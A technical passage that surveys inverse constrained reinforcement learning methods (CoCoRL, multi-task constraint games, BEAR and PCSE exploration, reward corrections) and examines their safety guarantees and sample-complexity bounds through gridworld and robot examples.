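The estimate n^(d/2) comes from a theorem about polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. For a fixed number of dimensions d, a polytope with n sides has at most on the order of n^(d/2) vertices. The true safe set has other sides besides the n constraints, because the environment also limits which feature expectations any policy can reach. Without those limits, three constraints in ten dimensions would have no vertices, since at least ten sides must meet at a vertex.

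A small example shows that the omission can invalidate the guarantee. Take two features and three constraints that rule nothing out. Then N = 3, and the formula asks for 244 policies. The robot fetches goods from 100 shelves arranged in a circle, and the features are the two coordinates of the shelf it visits. Each customer wants the shelf that lies furthest in some direction, so every shelf is a vertex. Suppose one shelf is popular and each of the other 99 is the best choice for one customer in 245. After 244 demonstrations, the probability that the next customer needs an unseen shelf is

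99 × (1/245) × (244/245)²⁴⁴ ≈ 0.149

This is about three times the promised 5%. The proof is valid if N is an upper bound on the number of vertices of the whole safe set, so n has to include the sides of the attainable set. Suppose the attainable set in the ten-dimensional example is a cube, which has 20 sides. With the three constraints, the safe set can have up to 23 sides and 10,948 vertices. The published formula gives 2.7 million policies, and the sharper one gives about 81,000.

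The attainable set can be far more complicated than a cube. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If the robot uses its 400 occupancy entries as features, the attainable set may have up to 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) vertices, even without any constraints.

Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, studies a planner that must choose a set of permitted first actions before it learns its reward. Yang proves that this restriction loses no reward under every linear reward function only if the remaining plans reach every vertex of the feature polytope. The same geometric argument applies to a hull of demonstrations. In Yang's constructions, D yes-or-no choices produce 2ᴰ vertices without any safety constraint, and even with a fixed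 number of features, the number of vertices can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the planning problem.

Yang also shows that when each reward weight lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is the greatest distance from a missing vertex to the hull, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. In the shelf example, the loss from leaving out a single shelf is less than 0.3% of the circle's radius, because the line between its two neighbours passes very close to it. A learner that can accept a small regret may therefore need far fewer demonstrations than the vertex count suggests, although under the CoCoRL theorem any positive regret counts as a failure.

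#### Demonstrators who are only roughly optimal

Exactly optimal demonstrators choose policies at vertices, because almost every linear reward has its optimum at a single vertex. There are only finitely many vertices, and any vertex with zero probability of being demonstrated is also almost never optimal for a new reward from the same distribution.

The last row of the table concerns Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who choose a safe policy with probability proportional to e^(β × return). A higher β means they choose high-return policies more reliably. Returns in the example can differ by up to d/(1 − γ) = 100, and the proof uses e^(−100β) as a lower limit on the chance of seeing any given vertex. With β = 1, this limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁴ policies.

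This argument leaves out the number of policies the demonstrators choose from. When β is zero, they choose completely at random, but the formula gives a bound of only one policy. If there are M safe policies, the probability of choosing each one is at least e^(−βd/(1−γ))/M, so the bound has to grow by a factor of about M.

If the demonstrators can choose any random mixture of actions, the safe policies form a continuum, and the chance that a demonstrated policy is exactly at a given vertex is zero. No finite number of demonstrations then removes the regret for a task whose best safe policy is that vertex. The learned set can still approach the vertex, but slowly when there are many dimensions. If the policies are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, the chance that one comes within a tenth of the cube's width of a given corner in every coordinate is one in ten billion. The learned policies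 are still safe, because the mixture proof doesn't require the demonstrators to be optimal.

### Experiments on grids and roads

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten gridworlds, with 100 random seeds. They evaluated the learned constraints in the original setting, with new goals on the same grid, and in an environment with different dynamics. They compared CoCoRL with three baselines adapted from IRL. The first averages the rewards inferred from separate demonstrations, the second infers the rewards together with a shared penalty, and the third receives the true rewards and infers only the penalty.

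CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and their regret fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The IRL baselines often produced unsafe policies. On a small grid, a planner can calculate feature expectations exactly, so the theorem already guarantees safety. The speed at which regret falls is more informative because the theoretical bounds on usefulness are so large.

The second test used a driving simulator with several constraints, and the policies were parametric driving controllers. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that drove safely and earned high returns, and the inferred constraints transferred safely to a different task and a different environment. If the search finds no policy inside the hull, the system uses a fallback controller, so safe driving with few demonstrations may be due to this controller and not to what the learner inferred.

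The driving hull had only four dimensions, one for each kind of unsafe event, which helps explain why 200 demonstrations were enough. If each event total can lie anywhere between zero and its own limit, independently of the others, the safe region is a box with 16 corners. For that box, at the 5% level, the published formula for zero regret gives about 1,840 policies and the sharper one gives about 120. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because the corner argument doesn't cover drivers whose goals depend on anything other than the four events.

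The short list also answers the replay objection for this experiment, because the hull limits only how often the four unsafe events may happen, and the car can choose any route or manoeuvre within those limits. But the designers had already specified which events might be dangerous, so the learner only had to infer how often each was acceptable. That is much easier than discovering a hazard that no feature measures.

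## One constraint shared by many tasks

CoCoRL permits only policies whose feature expectations are mixtures of the demonstrators'. Kim and colleagues' method allows more behaviour because it is also given each task's reward and a class F of constraints that contains the true one. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table. The tasks have different rewards but share the constraint, so data from one task can help with the others.

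In this setting, a run has T steps, and each step costs between −1 and 1. J(π, c) is the expected undiscounted total of the cost c under policy π. The true cost is c*, and the expert's policy is π_E.

### A game between a planner and a constraint

The method is a game played in rounds. A policy player receives a constraint cᵢ and finds the policy πᵢ that earns the most reward while violating cᵢ no more than the expert does. A constraint player then picks the constraint in F that all the policies so far, taken together, violate most compared with the expert. The next round starts with this constraint. Over time, the constraint player forbids high-reward behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not.

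Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint in the sequence leads to a policy π with

J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + ε̄T  and  J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

Here r is the reward, and ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how much more it would have scored per time step by playing the best single constraint in every round. Standard online-learning algorithms make ε̄ shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

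The reward half holds because the limit in each round is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always allowed and the policy player can always match its reward. For the safety half, the constraint player's actual score is never above zero, since each πᵢ costs no more than the expert under cᵢ. Playing c* in every round would have scored the policies' average excess cost under the true constraint. The regret limits the difference between these two scores, so the average excess is at most ε̄T, and at least one policy's excess is no higher than the average.

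The learner cannot identify that policy because c* is unknown. But the bound on the average holds for every constraint in F at once, so a robot that picks one of the policies at random before each run has the same guarantee.

This guarantees safety only relative to the expert. If the expert uses the crossing on every run although the rules allow it on only 30% of runs, the learner may use it on every run too. The theorem applies to careless experts as well as careful ones, so it does not by itself guarantee that the cost stays below the true threshold.

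### Why one task forbids too much

Suppose any set of cells might be forbidden, and the only expert drives along the bottom row and up the right-hand column. Forbidding a cell that this expert never enters doesn't lower the constraint player's score, and raises it whenever the planner enters that cell. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward the policy for staying random (entropy regularisation), and a planner trained this way enters every reachable cell with some probability. The constraint player therefore forbids all 81 cells the expert never enters, 72 of which are safe. The learned safe set is then the same as the cautious robot's in the first section.

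When several tasks share one constraint, it has to allow every expert's route, so each new route shows that the cells along it are allowed. The multi-task version of the game first discards each constraint in F that any expert violates. It then uses one policy player per task and a single constraint player, which adds up the scores from all tasks. A new task has no expert from which to set a limit, so the planner uses a limit of zero.

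### Identifying the constraint exactly

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint works for tasks that nobody demonstrated. The first is that the learner has as many suitable expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which means 400 on the robot's floor and 40,000 on a floor of 100 by 100 cells. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so policies whose expected cost equals the limit lie on a flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the cost of every state-action pair. Determining such a surface takes as many independent points as the space has coordinates, and here each state-action pair is one coordinate.

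This count needs a correction for discounted problems. A robot leaves each cell about as often as it enters it, which gives one equation per cell that every occupancy measure must satisfy. The 100 equations leave 300 free dimensions, so 300 independent experts are enough to determine which policies are safe on that floor, although no number of experts can determine all 400 costs separately. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses the same equations to study inferred rewards.

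The experts also have to be linearly independent. The published condition, that no expert is a mixture of the others, is too weak. For example, no corner of a hexagon is a mixture of the other five, but all six lie in one plane, so we can't learn anything from them about directions outside it.

Each expert must also take every move in every cell with nonzero probability. This condition rules out hard constraints, because a safe expert never enters the stairwell. It is even more restrictive for exactly optimal experts. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's optimality conditions, a policy that takes every move can be optimal only if the reward is a multiple of the constraint's cost, apart from terms that change every policy's return equally. The robot would have to be rewarded for the same behaviour that the constraint limits. The geometric argument requires only independent experts who each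 use up the limit.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed as a weakness of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that there are few guarantees on how accurately it recovers constraints. Kim and colleagues consider recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. A robot doesn't need to know the constraints on places that no task will give it a reason to enter.

### Averaging over randomly drawn tasks

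The second condition is statistical. The K demonstrated tasks are independent draws from some distribution, and the new task comes from the same one.

Take one constraint, and for each task compare the planner's cost with the expert's. Suppose these differences lie in an interval of width W. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average over K tasks is more than ε away from the average over all possible tasks is at most 2e^(−2Kε²/W²). For this to hold for every constraint in F, the probability has to be multiplied by |F|, the number of constraints. Setting the result to δ gives

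K ≥ (W²/(2ε²)) ln(2|F|/δ)

Kim and colleagues use W = 2T, so K is of order (T²/ε²) ln(|F|/δ). This W is correct if costs lie between 0 and 1, but costs between −1 and 1 give totals between −T and T, so the differences can lie between −2T and 2T. W is then 4T, and the learner needs four times as many tasks.

Ruling out negative costs also repairs two steps in the proof of the final theorem. First, the method discards every constraint that some expert violates, but the theorem assumes only that experts are safe on average, so one careless expert could eliminate the true constraint. Second, a cautious expert may have a total cost of −5 on some task, while the planner may go up to the limit of zero, so the planner's cost can exceed the expert's by 5 even if the learned constraint is exactly right. If costs are never negative, a zero average means every expert's total is zero, and neither problem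 arises. However, only hard constraints fit this form. To express a limit of 0.3 crossings per run as a limit of zero, a designer would have to subtract a little from the cost of every step, making most costs negative.

The estimates also have to hold for every pair of constraints, because the game uses one constraint to score policies that the planner found under another. This replaces |F| with |F|² and at most doubles the logarithm.

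The final theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some constraint in the sequence keeps the average excess cost across tasks below ε̄T + 3εT and the average loss of reward below 2εT. In the formula for K, ε is an error in the total cost of a run, but the theorem multiplies it by T, as if it were an error per step. Taken literally, the theorem would require a number of tasks proportional to T⁴ to keep the total excess at a fixed level. The proof requires only a number proportional to T², because ε is already the error in the total and does not have to be multiplied by T.

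The table gives K for W = 2T, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, where T is the number of moves between opposite corners.

| Floor | The forbidden cells form one rectangle | Any set of cells may be forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells, T = 18 | 7,600 tasks | 47,000 tasks |
| 100 × 100 cells, T = 198 | 1.6 million tasks | 540 million tasks |

The smaller floor has 3,025 possible rectangles and 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of cells. The logarithm of the number of sets is 100 × 0.69, which grows linearly with the number of cells, whereas the logarithm of the number of rectangles hardly grows. On a square floor, T² also grows in proportion to the number of cells, so if any set may be forbidden, a floor with 100 times as many cells needs more than 10,000 times as many tasks.

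With an ε of 1, the policy can still take one step in the stairwell on every run, and reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies every number in the table by 10,000.

Far fewer tasks are needed to make the planner useful. A constraint that would rule out the expert's policy on more than 5% of tasks has a probability of at most 0.95ᴷ of being consistent with K demonstrated tasks. About 1,450 tasks are enough to eliminate all such constraints with 95% confidence, even if the forbidden set could be any of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets. The planner then earns at least as much reward as the expert on at least 95% of new tasks. Kim and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality here too, and it would require about ten times as many tasks.

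### A safe average with an unsafe task

A bound on the average cost over tasks doesn't rule out a disastrous cost on a single task, as with the robot that served 20 addresses. If costs are never negative, the share of tasks with an expected cost of x or more is at most the average divided by x. Ensuring that at most 1% of tasks have an expected cost of 0.1 or more therefore requires an average below 0.001, which takes a million times as many tasks as the table shows.

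K also counts only tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "ignore all finite-sample issues", meaning errors from a limited number of runs. Their proof assumes that the learner has each expert's exact expected cost under every constraint in F, and that the planner solves each constrained problem exactly.

For the safety half, one run per task can be enough under a hard constraint. The run's recorded cost is correct on average and lies in the same range as the expected cost, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the average over tasks. The reward half is more fragile. If an expert passes through a cell once in a thousand runs, the recorded run probably won't include it. The learned constraint may then forbid that cell, and if the limit is zero, this rules out the expert's whole policy.

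### An ant and a maze

The first experiments used a simulated four-legged ant robot with about 30 state variables and runs of more than 1,000 steps. From 20 expert trajectories on a single task, the method inferred either a speed limit or a straight boundary the ant must not cross. The constraint class contained only linear functions of speed or position. Averaged over three random seeds, the learned limits came very close to the true ones. After ten rounds, the learner's total cost was 134 below the expert's in the boundary task but 22 above it in the speed task. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learner still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

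The multi-task experiment used a maze with ten goals. The ant could walk through the walls, at a cost of 1 per step. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the planners matched the experts in reward and cost, again over three seeds.

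This is good evidence that data from several tasks remove false constraints. It does not test safety on a new task, because all ten tasks supplied training data. The theorem does not guarantee safety on a new task either. With ten tasks and only two candidate constraints, its formula gives an error of 0.94T, which would allow the ant to spend almost the whole run inside walls.

### States where failure is inevitable

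A heavy robot racing towards the stairwell may be unable to stop in time. It has not broken the constraint yet, but no safe expert would be in its position. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning also marks such states as forbidden. The states that break the constraint form the failure set. The backward reachable tube adds every state from which the system cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind are as bad as possible.

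They first prove that an expert who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets. Their main theorem concerns a single round of the game with an exact solver. The constraint player trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

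log( how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it )

Both policies are entropy-regularised. The learner has no constraint yet, so it visits every state with nonzero probability. The expert does the same outside the tube but never enters it. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state. The classifier marks states as unsafe when the expert never visits them, which is why the single-task learner forbade 72 safe cells. With many tasks, no single expert has to visit every safe state, as long as the experts together do. Yang and Sibai use this theorem to justify the labels for their barrier functions, so they expect the learned unsafe set to be too large wherever the demonstrations leave safe states unvisited.

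Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with three state variables and a round obstacle, using demonstrations of about 200 tasks. They tested an agile version of the car, which could change speed and direction quickly, and a sluggish one. A numerical solver computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million points. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the sluggish car's was larger, as expected. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since each additional task requires another full round of reinforcement learning. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier work mostly used agile systems, which may be why the difference between tube and obstacle went unnoticed.

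### Moving the constraint to another robot

Because the tube depends on the dynamics, a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. Suppose a corridor leads straight to the stairwell. The robot's state is its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells ahead. In each step, the robot changes its speed, then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. Weak brakes can reduce the speed by 1 per step, medium brakes can reduce it by 2, and strong brakes can stop the robot at once. At speed 3, a robot with weak brakes still moves 2 + 1 = 3 cells before it stops.

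| Brakes | States from which a fall is inevitable |
|---|---|
| Weak | speed 2 with no free cells; speed 3 with 0, 1 or 2 free cells |
| Medium | speed 3 with no free cells |
| Strong | none |

If the demonstrators have weak brakes and the new robot has strong ones, the learned constraint forbids four states that the new robot could handle. At speed 3 with six free cells, the robot could reach the last cell before the stairs in two steps. The robot is still safe, but the constraint makes it slow down early and take three steps.

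When the demonstrators have stronger brakes than the robot, the danger depends on how the robot uses the constraint. Their demonstrations teach it to avoid only the stairwell. A planner that simulates the whole run with the robot's weak brakes will slow down in time, without losing any safety. A filter that checks only the next state will let the robot reach speed 3 with two free cells left, which is too fast to stop before it falls.

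In the example, a constraint learned from a moderately agile system does not make a sluggish one too cautious, contrary to what Qadri and colleagues expect. The medium-braked demonstrators add only one forbidden state, speed 3 with no free cells, and a robot with weak brakes has to avoid that state anyway. The same holds whenever the agile system's tube lies inside the sluggish system's tube, as Qadri and colleagues assume, because a sluggish robot that stays safe forever never enters its own tube and so never enters the smaller one.

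They also suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. In the corridor, this gives the set learned from the most agile demonstrators, so adding slower ones would not help. Combining systems could help when no single system is the most agile in every respect.

### Inferring rewards under known constraints

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. They show how much information about the reward a constraint can hide. In one example, an entropy-regularised expert repeatedly chooses between two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action's reward is higher by 2, so without the limit the expert would choose it 88% of the time. With the limit, the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time, but it would do the same for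 any reward difference of about 1.1 or more, so its behaviour gives only a lower bound on the difference.

A second ambiguity exists even without constraints. Suppose we assign any number η to each cell, and add to the reward of every move the η of the current cell minus γ times the expected η of the next one. Along a run, these terms cancel except for the η of the starting cell, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Researchers call this potential shaping. It also applies to costs, which is why 300 independent experts can be enough to determine which policies are safe on one floor, but not to determine the 400 separate costs. On a polished floor, the probabilities of the next cells are different, so the terms no longer cancel. Two costs that make the same policies safe on the old floor can then make different policies safe on the new one.

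Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with entropy-type regularisation, an inferred reward works for all small changes in dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment cannot determine the reward this precisely if any reward is possible. They can if the reward is a weighted sum of features and no such sum can reproduce potential shaping or the cost of a constraint. A designer who knows the dynamics can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix.

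They tested the condition on a grid of 36 cells. They inferred rewards from an expert's exact occupancy measure and then removed the constraints. With 20 features, one for each boundary cell, the condition held and the loss in return was practically zero. With a feature for every cell, the condition failed and the loss was 0.0017. Learners that ignored the constraints when inferring the reward lost 0.29 and 0.59.

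They also bound the number of trajectories needed to match the expert in the original environment, though this bound doesn't cover new dynamics. With d features between −1 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, (32/ε²) ln(2d/δ) trajectories are enough to come within ε of the best return per step. For 36 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 23,300 trajectories.

Experts in different environments can remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the dynamics of two environments under which two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant. But this result assumes that the experts are exactly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where the condition holds and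 both experts are almost optimal under the inferred reward, but the policy this reward produces in a third environment performs very badly.

Often the learner knows neither the rewards nor the constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that infers a shared constraint together with each expert's preferences. As the two-action example shows, no such method can tell a strong preference from a moderate one when the experts are at the constraint's limit, because both lead to the same behaviour there.

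## Exploring to recover every cost function that explains the expert (BEAR and PCSE)

Kim and colleagues count tasks in their guarantee and assume that the learner has exact expected costs and an exact planner. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps needed to learn about one environment and one expert. Their learner knows the reward but not the constraint or the probabilities of where each action leads. As it explores, it sees an action that the expert would take in each state it visits, so each unit of data is one step by the learner and one expert action.

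### Moves that would have paid

Different cost functions can explain the same expert, so the method tries to recover all of them. A cost function is feasible if no policy that respects it earns more reward than the expert's. Describing the set of feasible cost functions requires comparing single moves with the expert's behaviour. Let V_r(s) be the expected discounted reward of following the expert from state s, and let Q_r(s, a) be the expected discounted reward of taking move a in s and then following the expert. The advantage of the move is A(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s). V_c and Q_c are defined the same way for cost.

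Every state-action pair then belongs to one of three kinds:

- The expert makes the move. Its cost must match the expert's own, so Q_c = V_c.
- The expert never makes the move, although A > 0. It must cost more than the expert's behaviour, so Q_c > V_c. Otherwise the expert would have made it.
- The expert never makes the move, and A ≤ 0. The reward alone explains why, so the set adds no extra cost, and Q_c ≤ V_c.

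In the earlier example of the detour around the stairwell from (3, 5) to (7, 5), the agent now receives a reward of 1 on arrival. The safe route of eight moves has a discounted return of 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and the four-move route across the stairs has a return of 0.9³, or 0.73. Moving right onto the stairs therefore has an advantage of 0.25, so it must have a cost. Moving left has a negative advantage, so it gets no cost.

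The third rule is a convention. The expert would avoid or be indifferent to a move that brings no extra reward, whether it is harmless or deadly, so the expert's behaviour doesn't show which it is. Yue, Li and Liu choose the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour.

The result covers hard constraints. It also covers cumulative constraints with a positive threshold, but only if the expert is deterministic. This second case is narrow because the best policy under a cumulative constraint is often stochastic, as with the shortcut in the CoCoRL example.

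### How counting errors become cost errors

All feasible cost functions have the form

c(s, a) = A(s, a) ζ(s, a) + V_c(s) − γ E[V_c(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and ζ is a non-negative weight for each pair. Under a hard constraint the expert's cost V_c is zero, so only the first term remains. The cost can then be any positive number up to the maximum on moves that would have paid, and it is zero on all others.

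The learner estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy by counting. Errors in either one distort the advantage A, and errors in the transition probabilities also distort the last term. The weight ζ magnifies the error in A. If a move has an advantage of only 0.1, ζ must be 10 to give it a cost of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the advantage becomes an error of 0.1 in the cost. The smallest non-zero advantage, A_min, therefore appears in the bound. After N visits to a pair, with probability at least 1 − δ for all pairs at once, the cost error is at most

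σ √(ℓ/(2N)), with σ = γ C_max (R_max(3 + γ)/A_min + 1 − γ)/(1 − γ)²

Here R_max and C_max are the largest reward and cost of a single step, and ℓ = ln(36SAN²/δ), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. On the robot's floor, with R_max = C_max = 1, A_min = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, σ is 0.9 × 39.1/0.01, or about 3,500. With δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible cost, until the robot has tried each move in each cell about 320 million times.

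A cost error can recur at every later step, so the error in the total discounted cost can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger. On the floor, that is another factor of 10.

### The criterion and the first bound

The PAC criterion compares the estimated set of cost functions with the true one in both directions. For every feasible cost function, the estimated set must contain one whose cost values Q_c are within ε of its own, which makes the estimate complete. Every cost function in the estimated set must also be within ε of a feasible one, which keeps the set from being too large. Both conditions use policies that are optimal under the cost function in question and must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

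The first algorithm, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), treats uncertainty as a reward. In each round it finds a policy that collects as much of the current error bound as possible, follows it for a few episodes and updates the counts. It stops when the largest error bound, divided by 1 − γ, is at most ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples is at most

σ²SA/((1 − γ)²ε²)

For the robot's 400 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹³. The constants and logarithms in the proof raise it to about 10¹⁶.

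The bound is linear in the number of state-action pairs, so a floor of 100 by 100 cells needs 100 times as many samples as one of 10 by 10. The horizon matters much more because the bound contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻⁶, with (1 − γ)⁻⁴ coming from σ² and (1 − γ)⁻² from the rest of the formula. Crossing a floor ten times as wide takes about ten times as many moves, so the designer would also raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99. That multiplies the bound by more than a million, even if the smallest advantage stays at 0.1. Together, the larger floor and the higher γ multiply the bound by about 10⁸.

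These figures describe the worst case for a learner that knows nothing about the dynamics. If the designer knows that the wheels never slip and that the expert always makes the same move in the same cell, the algorithm needs only one sample of each of the 400 pairs to learn everything it can.

Hard constraints also need less precision than the criterion requires. A planner only needs the set of moves with a positive advantage, because any positive cost on a move forbids it. If every positive advantage is at least 0.1, estimating all advantages to within 0.05 is enough. By the same inequalities, this takes about 5 × 10¹¹ samples, including logarithms.

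Exploration itself is not safe. BEAR's stopping rule requires the robot to try every move in every cell about four trillion times, including the twelve moves that lead onto the stairs. The expert also has to show what they would do on the stairs. This is feasible only in a simulator or where violations during training do no harm.

### When the second algorithm needs fewer samples

BEAR reduces uncertainty about all policies, including poor ones. PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) explores only with policies that might be optimal. These policies must have an estimated cost close to the lowest possible. They must also have a high estimated reward, because a constraint is detectable only where there is reward to gain.

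Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's and

σ²(6ε′ + ξ)²SA/(A_c²ε²)

where ε′ is the accuracy in the round before the last, ξ is the threshold, and A_c is the smallest extra cost of a wrong move. The second expression is smaller when 6ε′ + ξ is less than A_c/(1 − γ). PCSE should therefore help most when the horizon is long, the threshold is tight and every wrong move is clearly costly. With ε′ near 0.1, a threshold of zero and an extra cost of 1, the comparison is 0.6 against 10, and the bound falls by a factor of about 280.

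This improvement is less well supported than the first bound. The theorem takes the minimum of the extra cost over all moves, and the lowest-cost move in each state has an extra cost of zero. Taken literally, the theorem makes the second expression infinite, so PCSE's bound is the same as BEAR's. Restricting the minimum to wrong moves gives a finite number, but the published proof doesn't cover that case. For a policy that makes only the lowest-cost moves, one step of the proof would require the estimates to be exact already.

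### A perfect estimate that leads onto the stairs

The criterion controls errors in the cost values of feasible cost functions. It does not require the true cost function to be feasible in this sense, and under the third rule the true cost function may be infeasible.

Suppose the expert's goal is the bottom-right corner of the floor, (10, 1). From every safe cell, some shortest route to that corner avoids the stairwell. From (3, 5), for example, the robot can go down to row 3 and then right, which takes 11 moves, no more than any route across the stairs. Suppose also that an expert who ended up on the stairs would take a shortest route from there. Then no move on the floor has a positive advantage, and the only feasible cost function is zero everywhere.

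A learner with unlimited data recovers this set exactly, so it satisfies the criterion for every ε and δ. But it has learned that nothing is forbidden. If it must next go from (3, 5) to (7, 5), it drives straight across the stairwell, because that route earns 0.73 and the safe one earns 0.48.

More experts help only if their tasks would reward entering the dangerous area from the side the robot will later approach. An expert with the goal (7, 5) would earn more reward by entering the stairwell from column 3, so three of the twelve moves onto the stairs get a cost. Entering from below would still earn nothing extra, so those moves still get no cost, and a robot sent from (5, 3) to (5, 7) would still drive through the stairwell.

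Yue, Li and Liu acknowledge on their conference poster that if a policy earns no more than the expert, the underlying constraints "may or may not be violated". The motion-planning method of Chou and colleagues uses similar evidence but leaves such doubtful cells out of its proved-safe set. The minimal cost set treats them as safe, so its estimation guarantee does not carry over to a new goal.

### Four gridworlds and a maze

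The experiments used four seven-by-seven grids with different forbidden areas. The agent could move in eight directions, but each move had a 0.05 probability of failing and sending it in a random direction. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and incurred a cost of 1 in a forbidden cell. Yue, Li and Liu compared BEAR and PCSE with four other ways of exploring: random moves, mostly greedy moves, a preference for uncertain choices, and a preference for variety.

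Over five random seeds, the learned policies gradually approached the expert's reward and cost, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. A third measure was the overlap between the inferred constraint and the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. In two of the four grids, this score levelled off below 1 because the method recovered only some of the forbidden cells. Entering the other cells would have brought no extra reward, so missing them did not affect performance on the demonstrated task. The same omission could cause an accident on another task, as in the stairwell example.

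PCSE also inferred a constraint in a simulated maze, five metres on a side, where the agent pushes a ball towards a goal and one cell is forbidden. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity. Because these are continuous, the learner cannot count visits to each state, so it uses a density model to estimate how familiar a state is. The two sample bounds apply only to finite state spaces, so they do not cover this test.

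### Hiding the constraint inside the reward

Inferring a constraint requires searching over cost functions, penalty weights and policies at once. A simpler method learns a correction to the known reward that makes the expert's policy optimal without any constraint. Hugessen and colleagues found in experiments that this method worked at least as well. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the sample complexity of the two methods and then tests what happens when the environment changes.

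They assumed a generative model, meaning that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will instead of having to travel there. The bound for the reward correction is of order

4γ²R_max²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

which is 1.3 × 10⁹ on the robot's floor. The corresponding figure for constraints is about 5 × 10¹³, nearly 40,000 times as large. A factor of 100 comes from the two extra powers of 1/(1 − γ), and most of the rest comes from dividing by the smallest advantage. The reward correction avoids both because it doesn't need to find out which moves would have paid.

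But a correction is a penalty of fixed size, so a new reward can outweigh it. In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe state explains this choice by reducing the unsafe path's value to 0.5. In a second environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. After the same correction, the unsafe path is worth 1, so the planner takes it. A learned hard constraint would still forbid it. CoCoRL's example of two customers who needed different penalties for the same shortcut shows the same weakness.

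Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that, under a hard constraint, every inferred cost function keeps the agent in the new environment away from state-action pairs that have a positive advantage over the expert in both environments. The guarantee therefore covers only dangerous pairs that would also have improved on the expert's return in the original task. In the stairwell example with the goal in the corner, there are no such pairs, so the lemma gives no guarantee. Under a cumulative constraint, the agent is not certain to avoid even the pairs that meet this condition, although the inferred cost still holds up better than a correction does when the reward changes.

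A separate theorem bounds the loss of optimality after a transfer. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that policies keep exploring enough to visit every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency. Up to constants, the loss is then at most the larger of two terms. The first term is the squared error in the learned cost multiplied by the squared sine of an angle that measures how much the dynamics differ, so it is zero if the dynamics stay the same. The second term measures how badly the learned cost fits the new reward under the old dynamics, and better knowledge of the dynamics does not reduce it.

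The experiments tested both methods on four seven-by-seven grids. In the new environments, the chance of a random move rose from 0.05 to 0.1, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The reward correction converged faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. The policies based on inferred costs became safe in the new environments and approached the expert's reward. This is good evidence that a larger reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. But a larger reward at the goal makes the same shortcuts more attractive, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that would be worth entering only if the goal were different.

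### What learning costs when the constraints are known

Some of these samples would be necessary even if the designer wrote the constraints down, because the learner would still have to discover the dynamics. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, studied this case for episodes of H steps and N known constraints. With a generative model, their algorithm comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds no threshold by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

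(256/ε²) S²AH³ ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ)

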